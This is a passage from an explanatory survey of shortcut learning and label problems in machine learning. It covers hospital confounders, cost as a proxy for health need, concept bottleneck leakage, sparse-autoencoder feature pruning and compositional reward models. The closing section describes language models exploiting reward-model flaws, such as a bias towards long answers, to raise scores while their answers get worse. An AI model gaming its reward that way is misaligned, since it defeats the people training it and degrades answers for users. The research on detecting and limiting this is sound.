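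The right fix depends on the cause. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment differs. Reweighting the training cases to resemble the new hospital's patients does not help, because it only changes how common each reading is, and the same reading still means different things at the two hospitals. The hospitals need to calibrate their equipment, ideally by measuring some of the same patients with both devices. Subtracting each hospital's average reading is easier and would remove the false signal from the protein test at A and B. But if a genuine marker of disease were higher at A because more patients there were ill, subtracting the averages would also remove part of that real difference.

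### Health costs as a label for health need

Good features cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known case in 2019. US health systems chose patients for extra care with an algorithm whose label was health costs, used as a proxy for health need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so among people with the same score, Black patients were sicker.

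Another invented example shows why greater accuracy would not help. A programme accepts patients whose predicted costs are at least $10,000.

| Patient | Health need | Spending per unit of need | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Ben | 15 | $600 | $9,000 |

A model that predicts costs perfectly accepts Anna and rejects Ben, who is sicker.

In principle, a different choice of inputs could put these two patients in the right order. Suppose half of all patients have Anna's spending per unit of need and half have Ben's, with the same range of needs in both groups. A model given only need would predict $800 per unit, which gives $8,000 for Anna and $12,000 for Ben. But it would predict cost less accurately, so the other model would score better on any test against the label. Real records also contain no pure measure of need, since visits, diagnoses and past spending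 are all lower for people who have trouble getting care. Choosing different inputs might therefore reduce the damage, but the label would still be wrong, and the reliable fix is to predict something closer to need.

Labels that people assign have similar problems. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, uses automatic essay grading as an example. Human graders score essays for "writing quality", and a model learns to reproduce the scores. Errors can enter at either stage, and the model can at best copy the graders. Anglin recommends a precise definition of the construct, a published measure of how often labellers agree, and detailed instructions for them. One research group wrote 74 pages of instructions for recognising a single kind of question that teachers ask.

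Agreement among graders is a weak safeguard against mistakes they share. If every grader gives long essays higher marks, they will agree closely, and a model that counts words will appear very accurate. A better check is to compare the model's predictions with a second measure of the quality of interest, one that wasn't used in training, separately for each group of people. For a programme like the one above, the second measure could be the number of chronic illnesses, compared across groups of patients with the same predicted cost. The second measure can have flaws of its own, since a count of diagnosed illnesses misses many of those in people who rarely see a doctor.

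### Three checks and their blind spots

Three checks need no new data beyond a record of where each case came from and which values are missing:

- Score the model within each site, so that differences between sites cannot help it.
- Try to predict the site from the approved features.
- Try to predict the label from the pattern of missing values alone.

The table applies them to three invented features at hospitals A and B, where 40% and 10% of patients are ill. One is the protein test. Another is a test with random results that doctors order for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The last is a genuine marker that is positive in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. All figures in the table are AUCs for the best use of each feature.

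| Check | Protein test | Test ordered on suspicion | Genuine marker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predict illness, pooled data | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predict illness within each hospital | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predict the hospital | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Predict the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predict illness from missing values alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

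Scoring within hospitals exposes the protein test but not the test ordered on suspicion, because doctors at both hospitals order it in the same way. It also needs enough cases. With $n_1$ ill and $n_0$ healthy patients, the AUC of a worthless feature varies by chance with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}},$$

which is 0.097 for B's 10 ill and 90 healthy patients. A worthless feature could therefore easily score anywhere from 0.31 to 0.69 there. The AUC also ignores errors that affect everyone at a hospital equally. If a model combines the protein test with the genuine marker, it may rank patients well within each hospital and still give everyone at a new hospital far too high a risk.

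Checking whether the features predict the hospital can give false alarms. The genuine marker scores 0.59 only because more of hospital A's patients are ill. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes this effect, but not the effects of other real differences between the patients, such as age. A high score shows that the features contain information about the hospital, but not that the model misuses it. The check should also use all the features together, because features that are weak predictors individually can be strong in combination. If 20 independent, normally distributed features each differ between two hospitals by 0.3 standard deviations, each alone predicts the hospital with an AUC of only 0.58, but together they reach 0.83.

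Only the missing-value check separates the test ordered on suspicion from the genuine marker. It does not flag the protein test, because every patient had it. It would also miss a test that every patient receives but doctors perform earlier when worried, unless the researcher includes the timing.

Several of the documented cases would pass all three checks. Asthma predicts survival within any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care, does not identify the hospital, and can be recorded for every patient. Tumour volume predicts survival everywhere. None of the checks can detect a poor label, because they all take the label as correct.

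If the checks reveal a cue that identifies the site, rebalancing the training data can remove its false relation to the disease. At A and B, a researcher could repeat the records of ill patients until half of the records at each hospital came from ill patients. The pooled AUC of the protein test would then fall from 0.70 to 0.50. The model's predicted risks would need to be corrected for the true disease rates before anyone used them. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, combined rebalancing with methods that separate information about a known confounder from information about the disease inside an image model. The combination worked better than rebalancing alone. They also found that models with similar accuracy could differ in how well they had separated the two kinds of information. These methods require a label for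 the confounder, so they cannot remove an unidentified one.

Developers of image models often use maps that highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced a prediction to look for unknown shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of making such maps on networks that distinguished cats from dogs. In one training set, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared on half of each, and a third set had no watermark. When the watermark no longer indicated the animal, the AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had used it.

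The maps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps emphasised that area, while its correlation with the animal during training explained at most 3%. The maps behaved much like a filter that detects edges, so a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network relies on it. Comparing accuracy on pictures with and without the correlation was much more informative, but the researchers had to know about the watermark already.

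## Restricting models of images, text and language-model internals to named concepts

Choosing features by prior knowledge is simple when the data form a table with named columns. It is harder with photographs, because no specialist can say whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 is relevant to identifying a bird. The usual solution is to have one model compute named features from the pixels, and then base predictions on those features. This keeps shortcuts out only if the computed values contain what their names describe and nothing else.

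### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model consists of two networks. The first takes the raw input $x$ and predicts concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "has a red wing" or "has a hooked beak". The second predicts the target, such as the bird's species, from the concept scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the target. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, developers train the first network and then train the second on the first network's concept scores. In joint training, they train both at once. With all three methods, a person who spots a wrong concept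 score can correct it, and the second network then makes a new prediction.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) includes an early test of whether bottleneck models rely less on shortcuts. The researchers cut birds of 200 species out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. A standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, while three bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share each concept, such as red wings, so each concept appeared on many backgrounds in training and the background was a poor guide to it.

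The bottleneck models still misclassified about half the birds. They got 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% on ordinary bird photographs, which suggests that the first network had also learned to use the background. The researchers warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) compared concept bottlenecks with standard networks and found no consistent gain in robustness. The bottlenecks changed which alterations to an image affected the predictions.

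A named concept can itself be a shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) directly tests selecting concepts by meaning, using pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background was a misleading cue. Some concepts described the bird and others the background. Retraining the models with only the bird concepts raised accuracy in the worst-performing groups by 6 to 13 percentage points and overall accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

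Deleting the background concepts without retraining had very uneven effects. In one model, accuracy rose by 40 points for landbirds on water but fell by 23 points for waterbirds on land and by 53 points for waterbirds on water. The remaining weights worked badly alone because training had fitted them to work alongside the background concepts.

Even a good choice of concepts does not protect the first network from learning shortcuts. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), all the odd digits in the training images were green. Every model tested learned this link and failed on new images. When the researchers supplied the correct digit by hand, a model that used a causal diagram of the concepts judged whether the digit was odd with about 90% accuracy, and it improved more than any other model. Its first network still confused colour with number, although the diagram had kept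 colour out of the second step.

### Information that the names do not describe

A concept score can be correct and still contain information about the background. Suppose a bottleneck model has one concept, "has horns", and must tell cows from horses. This invented table shows its training data.

| Animal | Number | Background | Score for "has horns" |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Horned cow | 40 | Grass | 0.95 |
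| Hornless cow | 10 | Grass | 0.20 |
| Horse | 50 | Stable | 0.05 |

Rounded to yes or no, the score is right for all 100 animals. A rule that then calls horned animals cows and hornless ones horses is right for 90. But grass raises the unrounded score of a hornless animal from 0.05 to 0.20, so the second network can infer the background without seeing the picture. It can classify all 100 animals correctly by calling every animal that scores above 0.10 a cow. If the horses move onto the grass, they also score 0.20, so the model calls all 50 of them cows and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the rule based on the rounded score is still right for 90.

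Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the graded scores $\hat{c}$ add about the target once the yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Among the 60 hornless animals, one in six is a cow, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about whether each is a cow or a horse. Averaged over all 100 animals, the uncertainty is 0.39 bits, and the graded scores remove all of it. Leakage is therefore 0.39 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to tell cows from horses.

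Leakage can also make a correction harmful. If a person corrects a hornless cow's score for horns from 0.20 to 0, the prediction changes from "cow" to "horse".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can happen even when the concepts are useless for the task. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a classifier using their true values could only guess. A classifier using the model's graded concept scores was right 69% of the time. The researchers had trained the network that produced these scores before introducing the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward encoding that distinction. The scores reflected how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5, which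 differs between odd and even digits.

Yes-or-no concepts reduce the problem but do not always remove it, because many yes-or-no answers can together describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. They propose measuring how much more information each predicted concept contains about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the label's entropy. This measure is 0.39 in the example with horns. It was close to zero for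 independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts. On all eight datasets they tested, higher values went with worse results after concepts were corrected.

A low score does not, however, show that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Bird species and missing concepts

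*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the field's standard test, which consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has concept labels from one online worker, but developers usually replace these with the majority labels for the species. Every photograph of a species then has the same labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of sight. The original and majority labels differ for about 18% of photograph-concept pairs. A model trained on the majority labels can score perfectly on concepts by identifying the species first and then assigning its usual features, whereas a concept bottleneck should identify the species from its features.

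Given only the workers' descriptions, the best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues then limited the first network to small patches of each image. The accuracy they could get from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, which means that much of the extra information had come from outside these patches. Even then, the model often used the head to judge the body, wings and tail. In a popular design that represents each concept with a list of numbers, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept's score.

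The audit shows that naming a concept does little to control which parts of an image a model uses. However, the 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the workers made mistakes and a photograph can contain finer detail than a yes-or-no description. The extra information is also not necessarily a shortcut, since a bird's head is good evidence of its species in any setting.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every concept that matters. A strict model with only 22 bird concepts reached 47.6% accuracy, while one that also had 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. Correcting concepts still improved the model with unnamed values if training had also penalised its errors when all the concepts were correct. That model's second step gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts as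 the strict model's did.

This is another form of the argument for using all available features, and it has the same weakness, because five hundred unnamed values can encode the background as easily as the shape of a beak. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. The accuracy figures therefore support allowing leakage when conditions stay the same, but they don't show that it defends against shortcuts.

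Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, also dispute whether this kind of leakage is harmless. They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large damage however close a model comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. Training a model to do well when every concept is correct also doesn't guarantee that it will do well when a user corrects only two or three. They add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Together, the two penalties made harmful corrections rarer and less damaging without reducing accuracy, but the model still contains the unnamed information.

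Parisini and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of training several classifiers on the true concepts before building the full model. If none is accurate enough, the concepts are incomplete, and developers must find better ones, accept lower accuracy or allow leakage. In the bird example, this check would have revealed the problem at the start.

### Removing irrelevant features from a language model

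Concept bottlenecks require people to name the concepts in advance. Alternatively, a network can find its own features for people to judge afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

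Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using a small language model's internal activity on their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as occupation. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each job, the classifier was right only about 62% of the time.

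The researchers estimated how much each internal feature affected the classifier's output and used the estimates to narrow the set to 67 features for inspection. They judged 55 irrelevant to occupation, many of them because they concerned gender, and switched them off. Accuracy rose to about 88%. Retraining on the same one-sided data raised it to 93%, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

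This is some of the strongest evidence that human judgement can supply information that the training data lack. The method combines interventions, which identify the features that influence the classifier, with prior knowledge of what those features mean. The test favoured the method, though, because the researchers had created the shortcut themselves and so knew to look for gender, which is easy to recognise. A subtle cue that nobody expects would be harder to find.

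Later tests of sparse autoencoders were less encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers built on the same model's raw activity, including tests with scarce data, noisy labels and changes of domain. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage, and simpler methods were about as good at uncovering spurious correlations. Researchers at Google DeepMind also reported in 2025 that classifiers for detecting harmful requests did worse on unfamiliar data when they used a few sparse-autoencoder features than when they used all the raw activity.

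These results are consistent with those of the experiment on professors and nurses. The standard classifiers in the later tests used the training data to select from a list of features that people could interpret, choosing them by how well they separated the labels. The results show that such a list is not enough without good judgement about which features to keep.

A feature can also have a recognisable meaning without the language model using it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied 15 features that each responded strongly to a particular name in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences with the right name, and it was still correct on 98% of the prompts with all 15 features switched off. When the wording changed, the features often still responded to their names but had much less effect on the answer. This is weak evidence, from one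 small model and one artificial task, but it shows why judging a feature by the texts that activate it can mislead.

### Features located by intervention

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that a language model actually uses are more reliable predictors of whether its answers are correct when conditions change. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024, on five tasks.

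In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The method has three steps:

1. People describe how to solve the task. Here, the model must work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.
2. The researchers find where the model stores each intermediate result. They copy part of its internal activity from one prompt into another and check whether the answer changes as the description predicts.
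3. For a new prompt, they copy the activity at that location into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers change as expected, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly.

The researchers therefore use prior knowledge to describe the features they want, and interventions to find features that match the description. The method gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests with changed prompts. When the researchers replaced dollar signs with lira signs in the price task, the method had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for both the model's own confidence and a classifier trained on the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

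Huang and colleagues also trained the same simple type of classifier on different parts of the model's activity, which separates the effect of the choice of features from that of the rest of the method. The table gives each classifier's average AUC over the five tasks with familiar prompts and over the ten tests with changed prompts.

| Activity supplied to the classifier | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
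|---|---:|---:|
| Features located by intervention | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| End of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Activity outside the located features | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The located features were only slightly better than the end of the prompt on familiar prompts, but clearly better on changed ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden most of this advantage. However, the two locations gave almost identical results for two of the five tasks.

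The approach also depends on knowing how to solve the task. For an exam that covered subjects from law to algebra, the researchers could describe little more than the multiple-choice format, and on familiar prompts their method did no better than the model's own confidence. The experiment changed the prompts but not the underlying task, so it doesn't show what happens when the task changes.

### Scoring answers on named attributes

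The same choice arises when language models are trained with reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers in place of human judges, and is usually trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If it exploits flaws in the reward model, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. A common flaw is scoring answers higher for being long. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training in their experiments.

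Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, restricted the reward to named attributes. A language model rates each answer for qualities such as relevance, factual accuracy and readability. A logistic regression then learns from human comparisons how much each rating should count. If $s_k$ is the rating for attribute $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

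$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[s_k(A)-s_k(B)]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. In their experiments, this was less prone to over-optimization than a standard reward model, and it picked better answers from a set of candidates.

Named attributes may help partly because they limit how much a flaw can raise the reward. Suppose that "gives enough detail" is rated from 1 to 10 and has a weight of 0.4, and that padding raises the rating. An answer rated 6 can gain at most $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ points from padding, however long it gets. An unrestricted reward model that adds 0.2 points for every 100 words would add 4 points for 2,000 words of padding. The restricted model can still reward length up to its limit, because the language model that rates "detail" may itself favour longer answers.

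More recent methods use named attributes without restricting the reward model to them. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues had a language model list the qualities that should matter for a question. They created pairs of answers that differed in one of these qualities, and other pairs that differed only in irrelevant ways and should receive equal scores. Training on both improved average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%. This resembles adding stretched copies to the training data in the Rubber Ruler Test, because both methods supply people's knowledge through examples instead of a list of permitted inputs. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead penalises a reward model when its scores depend on irrelevant properties, and reports less bias towards long answers and towards agreeing with the user.

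*Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses explicit criteria, written as a checklist for each question. It attributes over-optimization mainly to reward models that cannot distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones, since training pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring answers. Checklists refined by comparing strong answers substantially reduced the problem. Because the criteria came partly from looking at answers, the gain came from both prior knowledge and data. A checklist written before seeing any answers might have missed the most important distinctions.
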